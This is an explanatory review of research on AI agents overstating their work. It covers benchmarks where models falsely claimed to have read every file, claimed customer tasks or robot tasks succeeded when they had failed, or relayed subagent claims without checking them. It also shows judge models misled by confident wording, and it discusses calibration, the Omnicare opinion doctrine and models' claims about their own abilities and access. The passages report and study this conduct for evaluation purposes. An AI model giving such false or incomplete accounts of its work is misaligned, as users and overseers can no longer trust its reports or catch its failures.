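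Even by this standard, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. Of the incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. To check the consistency of the judge model that assigned these labels, Smyth and colleagues had it grade all 774 incomplete reviews eight times. It assigned the same label all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, which matters less because both leave the reader with the same false belief.

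Some of the false claims were extreme. A Claude Sonnet 5 run opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. A Claude Opus 5 run opened 175 of 221 modules and said it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 it skipped.

Other reports misled readers with accurate details. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had done so, but a model can compile a module without reading it, and GPT-5.6 Terra never opened 85 of them. In another run, Gemini wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proof files after opening 21. Smyth and colleagues classed both as omissions because neither model explicitly claimed to have read everything.

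The models differed in how they misled. The table gives the outcomes for incomplete reviews by five of them.

| Model | Claimed full coverage | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |

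An evaluator who counted only specific false claims would rate Grok 4.6 far more honest than Fable 5. One who also counted omissions would rate them equally, since each hid the gap in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. Training a model to avoid explicit false claims could change its results from those in the second row of the table to those in the fourth without helping readers.

### Why the honest reviews missed the most

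Smyth and colleagues also measured the share of planted defects that each kind of run missed. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%, followed by runs that falsely claimed full coverage (58.2%), runs that did not disclose a gap (42.0%), and runs that touched every file (32.4%).

Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where defects were also harder to detect among so many files, so it would be wrong to conclude that admitting gaps makes an agent careless. Agents can also seldom report a defect they haven't seen. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

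A missed defect also does less damage when the reader knows which parts the model didn't fully read. One Opus 5 run found two of the three errors in a set of 240 proofs. It told its user that it had read 74 of them line by line, and that 113 unread proofs in one folder were "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A Fable 5 run on the infrastructure review missed the disabled fraud alarm, but it disclosed that it had only searched the monitoring files for certain problems, and the alarm was in one of those files. Users of either report could decide whether to check further and where to start. Of the 1,360 misses in runs that left files unread, 993 were in runs whose reports didn't disclose the incomplete reading.

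The comparison between 58.2% and 32.4% shows that a reader can't treat a claim of full coverage as a sign of good work. Even an accurate claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because runs that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects. The comparison pools models and assignments of different difficulty, so it doesn't show that overclaiming causes agents to miss defects.

There are other reasons not to generalise from these rates. Smyth and colleagues used only five assignments, and they chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the assignments mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Models that suspected a test may also have behaved better than usual, in which case the true rates for work like this are higher.

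In a further experiment with 1,200 runs, six of the models either had to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional model instances, or were not allowed to. Delegation raised the share of defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, although their number fell from about 276 to 183. Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because agents left less work unread, but it did not make them more candid about the work they left.

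When a model delegates work to a subagent, somebody also has to check the subagent's report. In its system card for Opus 5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Telling customers that it's done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that tell a customer a task is finished when the database shows otherwise, which the paper calls "false success". The main data came from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of the database. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs had failed.

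Among the failures, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a false claim of success. Patterns such as "successfully" and "has been processed" identified the claims, and this method matched human labels in 91.5% of a 200-run sample.

These percentages are shares of failures, but a customer knows only what the agent told her, not whether her request failed. In the airline tasks, 78% of all runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 89% of such claims were true. The claim is therefore informative, but about one in nine travellers who believed it would have no refund or no booking.

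In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer controlled the phone and could see whether the fix had worked, only 3% of failures were false successes. Advani suggests that independent verification may prevent false success but wants evidence from more settings of this kind before drawing a causal conclusion. The result supports showing users the evidence beside the agent's message.

Advani then looked at AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the labels don't depend on anyone's interpretation of their prose. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them. Of the remaining failures with an explicit status, agents had marked 75.8% as successes. This part of the study used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the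 figure is mainly useful for confirming that false success isn't an artefact of how one researcher read closing messages.

#### Judges that believe the closing message

Many companies would monitor for false success by asking a judge model whether each task was complete. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on the customer-service runs. The score was the probability that a judge would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification.

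The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the work was done. They rated runs that used words suggesting completion 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. In AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, they gave higher ratings to long sequences of actions instead, and scored 0.54 at best.

A much simpler program, which weighted words and pairs of words, scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen. A similar program that looked at sequences of app commands scored 0.95 on AppWorld. For the same amount of human review, these programs caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Because Advani had used wording to label the customer-service runs, the first program might have learned the labelling rules. But removing the 30 most telling words barely changed its score on an easier version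 of the test, and AppWorld's labels were not based on wording.

Judge models might still be able to check claims about work. The judge in OverclaimBench had a program-generated list of the files each agent had touched, whereas Advani's judges had to work out what had happened from the same conversation that could mislead a customer.

#### Obstructed tasks and ordinary sessions

Agents also claim success on tasks that are impossible to complete. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of the results, agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. These agents could only admit failure or hide it, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could also have read the remaining files.

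Fewer cases are visible in ordinary use than in tests. The study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions implies roughly one complaint about inaccurate self-reporting for every six sessions. This rate is lower than the test results partly because users miss some cases. A developer who receives a confident brief about 221 modules, for example, is unlikely to notice that the agent skipped 46 of them.

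### From o3 to the Claude 5 models

The problem attracted wide attention in April 2025, when the research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. Transluce found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, claimed to have a laptop and to have done things it never did. After the release, a user looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal reported that o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to confirm the details.

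No sensible person would believe those phone calls happened, so they resemble the kind of puffery that is too extravagant to take literally. But the user could still have believed that the café's details, which o3 had made up, came from a reliable source. Some commentators thought o3 was improvising what a human assistant might say, rather than trying to deceive. That is plausible for a claim to have spent a weekend reading, which gains nothing. It is a weaker explanation for claims about files and tests, which are easy to believe and are what the user hopes to hear.

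Developers now measure this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic for GPT-5.6. The technology company Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 system card put the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

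That is a large improvement, but 4.6% is a poor guide to what users of Fable 5 should expect. In 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs, the same model explicitly claimed to have done a complete review when it had not. The two tests set different tasks, and an agent that accurately describes a short coding task may still overstate how much of a long, tedious review it did. A developer's figure is most useful for comparing models on the developer's own test.

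The June system card also described everyday failures. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions of real work in which its staff used Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, and identified six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped nearly effortless checks and presented guesses as facts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags can cover much more than false reports, so they don't show how often Astra overstates its work. Two independent studies of robot control do provide figures for Astra.

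### Robots that declare the job finished

Agents that control robots have to judge success from camera images, which makes honest mistakes more likely than when they review files. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex on 30 tasks for robot arms, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance and folding a T-shirt. Most of the work took place in simulation. A separate program checked whether each attempt had succeeded, but the agent did not see the result and had to decide for itself when it had finished.

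When an attempt failed, the Claude agent still claimed completion 82.1% of the time and the Astra agent 70.9% of the time. Both claimed completion in more than 90% of all attempts, so their claims gave users little information about whether an attempt had succeeded. The Claude agent succeeded in about 70% of attempts, and 26.0% of its completion claims were false. A user who heard such a claim could therefore raise her estimate of success only from about 70% to 74%. For the Astra agent, the increase was from about 72% to 78%.

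*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for Astra on 25 other simulated robot tasks. Astra falsely claimed success in only 3 of 20 failed attempts and correctly reported failure in 14. The other three ended without a claim because the agent ran out of time or actions. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success more often, in 13 of 38 failures in one harness and 11 of 41 in another.

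The reporting format may explain part of the difference. In CodeActionBench, an agent ends every attempt with the same command, whether it has finished or is stuck, and must fill in a field stating whether it succeeded. In RUIBench, an agent either declares the task complete or gives up, and giving up may be harder for a model to choose. The tasks, cameras and time limits also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that changed only the reporting format.

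### Misjudgement and indifference

Some of these false reports surely arise because agents are bad at judging their own work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimates the originality of minor variations on existing work. An agent can't check an idea's novelty in a log, and human researchers misjudge novelty too.

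Misjudgement explains the false claims in the file reviews poorly. If agents had lost count of what they had read, those that had read almost everything should claim full coverage much more often than those that had read almost nothing. But Smyth and colleagues found that false claims of full coverage were roughly as common among runs that had seen under a tenth of the material as among those that had seen almost all of it. An agent whose claim doesn't depend on how much it read is behaving like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who speaks without regard for whether what he says is true.

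Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a proof that contained an incorrect step. When the model approved the proof, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. That looks like a sincere mistake about the mathematics. But in the same reports, the model said that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. The faulty step was the only one with no justification, which anyone could have seen without knowing any mathematics.

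For the robot tasks, Bai and colleagues tested whether the agents could have known that their claims were false. They showed a fresh judge model the final camera images that the agent had received before making the claim. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of the Claude agent's cases and 80.9% of the Astra agent's. In the Astra cases, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent, so the model could usually recognise the failure when asked to look.

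This is good evidence against a simple lack of ability, though it doesn't establish indifference. A judge with a clean context and one question has an easier job than an agent at the end of a long task, and a judge that was quick to find fault would also detect many failures. It is more telling that the agents usually didn't look at the scene again just before falsely claiming completion. This was true of 69.7% of the Claude agent's false claims and 92.1% of the Astra agent's.

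Lyu and colleagues counted errors in both directions. Across the three configurations with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, agents wrongly claimed success in 27 of 99 failed attempts and wrongly claimed failure in 2 of 126 successful ones. If the agents' judgement were merely noisy, they would have underrated their work more often. The imbalance could reflect either indifference or sincere optimism, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

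Giving agents better information is a more direct test. If they misjudge their work, telling them about a failure should stop most of the false claims. Bai and colleagues added an automatic check that reported failed grasps and placements to the agent. The agent claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed attempts without the check (87.5%) and 13 of 16 with it (81.2%), a difference of only one attempt. The check also covered only individual movements, not the whole task. A better experiment would show the agent a clear image of the unfinished task immediately before it reports, and count how often it still claims success.

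Agents rarely claimed false success in Advani's telecom tasks, where the customer could check. The difference from the other tasks is consistent with either indifference or misjudgement, because a customer who says that her phone still doesn't work also corrects the agent's mistaken belief. Reading the agent's private reasoning may help distinguish the two in individual cases, although OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Agents' numerical estimates of their own success are another source of evidence.

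Under the FTC's principle, a speaker needs a reasonable basis for a claim when making it. An evaluator can use this principle to fail many of these claims without settling the question. If an agent says it folded a T-shirt but hasn't looked at the shirt since trying, it has no basis for the claim. The log shows when the agent last looked, so a program can flag every claim of completion that follows an action with no observation in between.

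## Statements of confidence

American securities law gives a fairly exact account of when an opinion misleads, and by that account many confident statements from agents do. A statement like "I'm confident this works" could still seem to deserve the same lenient treatment as "Better Pizza", because it describes the speaker's state of mind as well as the software. A crash the next morning doesn't prove it false, since the speaker may really have been confident.

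### When an opinion misleads

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) concerned a company that supplied medicines to nursing-home residents. Before selling shares to the public, Omnicare filed a document stating that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The funds disclaimed any allegation of fraud, which they didn't need to prove because the statute makes companies liable for misleading statements in these documents regardless of intent.

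An appeals court had ruled that the funds only had to show that the opinion was wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, disagreed. "The coffee is hot" is a statement of fact, but "I think the coffee is hot" admits the possibility of error and remains true if the coffee turns out to be cold. She identified three ways in which an opinion can still lead to liability:

1. **The speaker doesn't hold it.** A chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market when she knows they come second.
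2. **It contains a false fact.** She adds that the televisions are the best because they use a patented technology, and they don't use one.
3. **It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable listener would expect.** A company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect some meaningful legal inquiry behind that sentence.

A speaker doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, a company could leave out the doubts. Listeners' expectations also depend on how precise the opinion is. Saying you believe a warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions suggests a more careful count than saying you believe it holds enough to meet demand. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether Omnicare had left out something important,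 such as a lawyer's alleged warning about one contract.

### Confidence without a test

Suppose an agent changes payment code, runs no tests and writes, "I'm confident this works." To show that the statement is insincere, an evaluator would need evidence that the agent didn't believe it, such as private notes in which it called the change a guess. If the agent had instead written, "I'm confident this works because all tests pass," the log would show that the reason was false, and the evaluator could ignore the question of how confident the agent was.

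The easiest fault to show is usually that a statement has no basis. A developer who reads a confident statement about payment code expects that somebody has run the code, and the log shows that nobody did. If the agent had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, she would not expect a test, and the same statement would be only an opinion. Evidence against the opinion also matters. Kagan said that investors expect an opinion to fit the information the speaker has. Similarly, an agent would mislead the developer if it saw a payment test fail and didn't mention it, but not if it left out a minor style warning.

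Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the rules about insincere opinions and false facts but objected to the one about omitted facts. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. By his reasoning, an agent that thought reading the code was enough would not have misled anyone. That makes sense for an expert with a good record of knowing when to check, but agents have a poor record. The robot-control agents that Bai and colleagues tested usually did not look at the scene again before falsely claiming to have finished.

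Scalia also accepted that "we believe" doesn't excuse everything. If a company wrote that it believed it had $5 million in cash, the public could assume that managers had done the necessary research. Readers could similarly assume that an agent that writes "I believe I ran all the tests" has checked, since its own tool calls are in the text in front of it.

Kagan's remedy was for a company to disclose the basis of its opinion or make clear how tentative it is. The agent could do both by writing, "I haven't run the tests, but the change is small and I expect it to work."

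### Overstatement and the Brier score

Even a sincere opinion with a proper basis is sometimes wrong, so one mistake doesn't show that a speaker is too confident. An evaluator has to collect many statements and compare what listeners take them to mean with how often they are right:

overstatement = probability the listener infers − actual rate of being right

Suppose a survey finds that users take "certain" to mean a 95% chance of being right, and a model is right on 70 of the 100 answers it calls certain. The overstatement is 95 − 70 = 25 points. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the overstatement runs from about 16 to 34 points, even if the survey figure is exact.

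Overstatement differs from calibration error when readers don't take a stated number at face value. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and states 95% confidence, but readers discount this to 80%. Its stated confidence is 25 points too high, but the overstatement is only 10 points.

The Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities. For each answer, let *p* be the stated probability that it is right, and let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², so lower is better. For the 100 answers above,

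- stating 0.95 every time scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725
- stating 0.70 every time scores 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21.

If a model states the same *p* every time and is right at a rate *a*, its score is (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term is the squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Here it is 0.25² = 0.0625, the difference between the two scores. Exaggeration therefore makes the expected score worse, which also makes the score useful in training. A model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of its accuracy, which is better than the score of the model that was always certain.

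### Confidence after finishing a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge finished work. They had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then gave each proposed change to a second agent running on the same model. This reviewer estimated the probability that the change was correct, and could read the code but not run the tests. In a second version, they prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

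| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Brier score | Brier score after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Every score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%. The estimates were also poor at distinguishing changes that worked from changes that failed. The three models' standard reviews had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. This measure, which Advani also used for judge models, shows how well the estimates rank successes above failures, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 perfect.

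Looking for bugs cut the gap between predicted and actual success by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a plausible one-line change failed after the standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still omit the new field, and had given the change a 25% chance.

For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, confidence fell by about 11 points on changes that worked and 12 on changes that didn't. The prompt lowered the model's confidence without making it better at distinguishing the two, and rescaling its original estimates would have calibrated them better. The other two models lost more confidence on failures than on successes, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Newer models have replaced all three, so the method may now be more useful than the percentages.

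Agents also express confidence during long projects. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked agents to improve on methods from recent machine-learning papers. In one run, an agent said "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method it was trying to beat. Earlier in the run, it had predicted that returns "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. The agent made each remark after changing the code or launching a job, without first checking the results.

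Another agent kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. Over eight hours it checked the log file at least six times and found it unchanged. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck but supposed that the output might be delayed. These cases show agents treating the start of an experiment as if it were a result. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such remarks are.

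### Confidence in answers to questions

Exam and trivia questions have known answers, which makes confidence easier to measure. Much of the 2026 evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took a hard exam with ten options per question. They got 16% to 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tasks, their stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers.

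Larger models can do much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, and Brier scores of 0.042 and 0.049. If each model had stated its overall accuracy every time, the Brier scores would have been worse, at 0.083 and 0.074. The stated confidence clearly helped to identify which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models made only nine and eight errors, too few for precise estimates.

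Even these good results depended on how the researchers asked for a confidence score. When they reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed an 80% threshold. Evaluators should try several wordings before giving a model a confidence rating. They should also check the answer key, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues corrected seven such mistakes and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries.

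Trivia is an easier test of a model's self-knowledge than finished work. A model can often tell whether it remembers a fact, but whether a program works may depend on code the model has never read. Accurate confidence on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in its own code is accurate.

### What internal signals reveal

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, and they can also measure confidence inside the model. A model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it might write next. It also produces activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model's answer is right.

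*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these signals in Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, but only 57.2% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe reached 0.805 on the same questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, and the result held for two other models.

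The evidence for agents is less direct. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small coding models on three kinds of task. In all nine combinations of model and task, methods that used the models' activations predicted success better than methods that used output probabilities. For the largest model on database tasks, a probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.624 for the average output probability. The researchers did not ask the agents how confident they were.

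Some internal signals are less useful. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), CodeLlama assigned an average probability of 0.962 to the pieces of text in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 to those in programs that failed. Terranova and colleagues found that output probabilities were the best-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions but did worse than ordinary hedging words on free-form answers. A high probability in free-form text may only mean that the sentence is fluent.

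A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are right shows only that the activations contain information about correctness. It doesn't show that the model knows it is wrong and says otherwise, because the process that produces the stated confidence may not use that information. Similarly, an eye-tracker might predict which exam answers a student will get wrong from how long she looks at each question, but that would not mean she was lying when she said she was sure.

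Cacioli describes several studies that support this more innocent explanation. One found that a model represented its likely accuracy and its stated confidence in perpendicular directions, so that one could change without the other. Another identified circuits that raised stated confidence on wrong answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, calls stated confidence a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. Cues that made models sound more confident did not make their words match their internal probabilities more closely.

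Insincerity in Kagan's sense requires a speaker who doesn't hold the stated belief, so poor transmission of this kind doesn't qualify. It would be better evidence of insincerity if the model's stated confidence rose when it had something to gain while the internal signal stayed the same. The model's written reasoning could help identify insincerity, but it is often incomplete. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article that had strongly influenced a forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same in 23% of cases.

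Whether or not the model's words are sincere, a developer that has a working probe could help users by showing its estimate beside them.

### Hedging everything

A model can avoid overstatement by expressing the same doubt about all its work. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 70 right. Each failure costs the developer $1,000, and a check costs $100 and always prevents the loss, so she should check any task she thinks has less than a 90% chance of success. Suppose the agent can also sort the tasks into 60 that it gets right 95% of the time and 40 that it gets right 32.5% of the time. The table compares three ways the agent could report its confidence, assuming the developer believes the figures it reports.

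| What the agent states | Overstatement | Brier score | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 25 points | 0.2725 | $30,000 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | $10,000 |
| 95% or 32.5%, depending on the task | 0 | 0.116 | $7,000 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but the developer learns nothing about which tasks went wrong and must pay for 100 checks. The more informative agent lets her check only 40 tasks and accept about three failures among the rest. The blanket 70% costs her $3,000. It also shifts the risk to her, because if she skips a check and the software fails, the agent has already warned her.

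A model's stated confidence can look well calibrated even when it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found this in five small models, using a common measure that groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The models scored well because their stated confidence clustered near their overall accuracy. How often a model repeated the same answer when asked again scored worse on this measure but was about twice as informative.

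A model can also become less confident during a task without its confidence becoming a better guide to whether it will succeed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success partway through the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The average fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed. Confidence fell on 97% of all tasks, so a user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped most of the tasks that were going to succeed.

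Scalia mocked the idea that companies should make their uncertainty clearer, asking whether they would have to write "In my highly tentative estimation?" Extra qualifiers are no more useful in an agent's report. A developer who reads "I haven't tested refunds" knows what to check, which isn't the case with "There may be errors," since that is true of nearly all software.

An evaluator can detect empty hedging by comparing how often the model hedges its right answers and its wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and hedges 80% of both its right and wrong answers, a hedged answer still has a 70% chance of being right. If it hedges only 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a hedged answer has about a 37% chance of being right and an unhedged one about a 90% chance.

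## Claims about abilities, access and identity

A log can disprove a model's claim to have run the tests, but no log of past actions can confirm or refute a claim like "I'm great at law", because it describes what the model could do. Models make several kinds of claim like this, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| General boast | "I'm great at law" | Results on many legal tasks, once someone has decided which tasks count |
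| Forecast | "I can fix this bug" | The model's success rate on similar bugs |
| Access or memory | "I can see your calendar" | The tools, files and past conversations that the harness makes available |
| Promise | "I'll send you the report tomorrow" | Whether the harness can start the model again without the user |

Users seldom have the evidence they need to check what a model says about itself. Courts first excused sales talk because buyers could inspect the goods, such as a horse, but someone who asks a model for legal help usually does so because she can't judge the answer herself. She could test it on ten questions she already knows the answers to, but even if it got them all right, she would learn little about whether its advice on her own lease was correct. The list of connected tools is in the harness, the software that runs the model, where she often can't see it. If the model promises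 to do something tomorrow, she has to wait until then to find out whether it will.

That leaves vagueness as the only excuse for a general boast, and it is a weak one in conversation. If a user asks whether a model can find the illegal terms in her lease and it replies "I'm great at law", she will reasonably take that as a yes. The reply is then a prediction of how well the model will do on her lease, and researchers can measure how accurate such predictions are.

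### Forecasts before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where each successive model improved.

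The researchers then tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, they told the model whether it had succeeded.

If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit on a contract is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars, so a model that maximizes average profit should accept whenever *p* is above one half. Suppose its real chance is 30% but it forecasts 60%. Under that forecast the expected profit is 20 cents, so accepting is rational, but the model accepts and loses 40 cents on average because the forecast is wrong.

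A cut-off fitted to each model's own estimates predicted nearly all of its decisions, which were consistent with sensible, somewhat cautious betting. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they saw their failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, though they also became slightly better at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Even after nine contracts, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

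These bets are useful evidence about sincerity, because a model that stakes its earnings on a forecast is at least treating the forecast as true. A sincere claim can still mislead if the model has little basis for it, and that fault is easier to find. A model that writes "I can fix this bug" usually has no record of how it did on similar bugs. Its developer may well have one, and could show the success rate to the model or the user.

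In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed, so their later estimates distinguished the two less well than their early ones. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fall during its tasks, so the direction of change seems to depend on the model and the type of task. In both cases, a mid-task estimate isn't necessarily more reliable just because the model has seen more of the problem.

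The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) give more recent figures in *Blind Spots*. They asked three models to predict their success on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems, repair code or process data. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is a leading model with publicly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. The tasks came from TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each gap is predicted minus actual success, in percentage points.

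| Model | Success, TBLite | Gap | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

Adding each model's gap to its success rate gives implied forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80% on TBLite. A user choosing between the models by asking each how well it would do would see forecasts that differed by at most nine points, while the actual success rates differed by as much as 31. The forecasts fell on the harder tasks, but by less than the success rates did.

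On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their own chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The same claim can therefore be much more reliable from one model than from another, and a user who has learned to interpret one model's forecasts may have to start again with the next. The comparison included only one large model, so it doesn't establish that size alone explains the difference.

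Understating an ability can also mislead, since a user who believes a model can't do something may pay for help she doesn't need. Puffery doctrine doesn't cover this because it is about boasts.

### Tools, files and conversations that don't exist

Claims of access are much easier to judge. A program can check "I can see your calendar" against the list of tools, because the harness either has connected a calendar or hasn't.

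Anthropic ran a test of this kind for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. In 500 prompts, the user asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no such tool was connected. Another 500 prompts had an empty template placeholder, a missing attachment or a reference to an earlier conversation that had never taken place. An honest model should point out what is missing.

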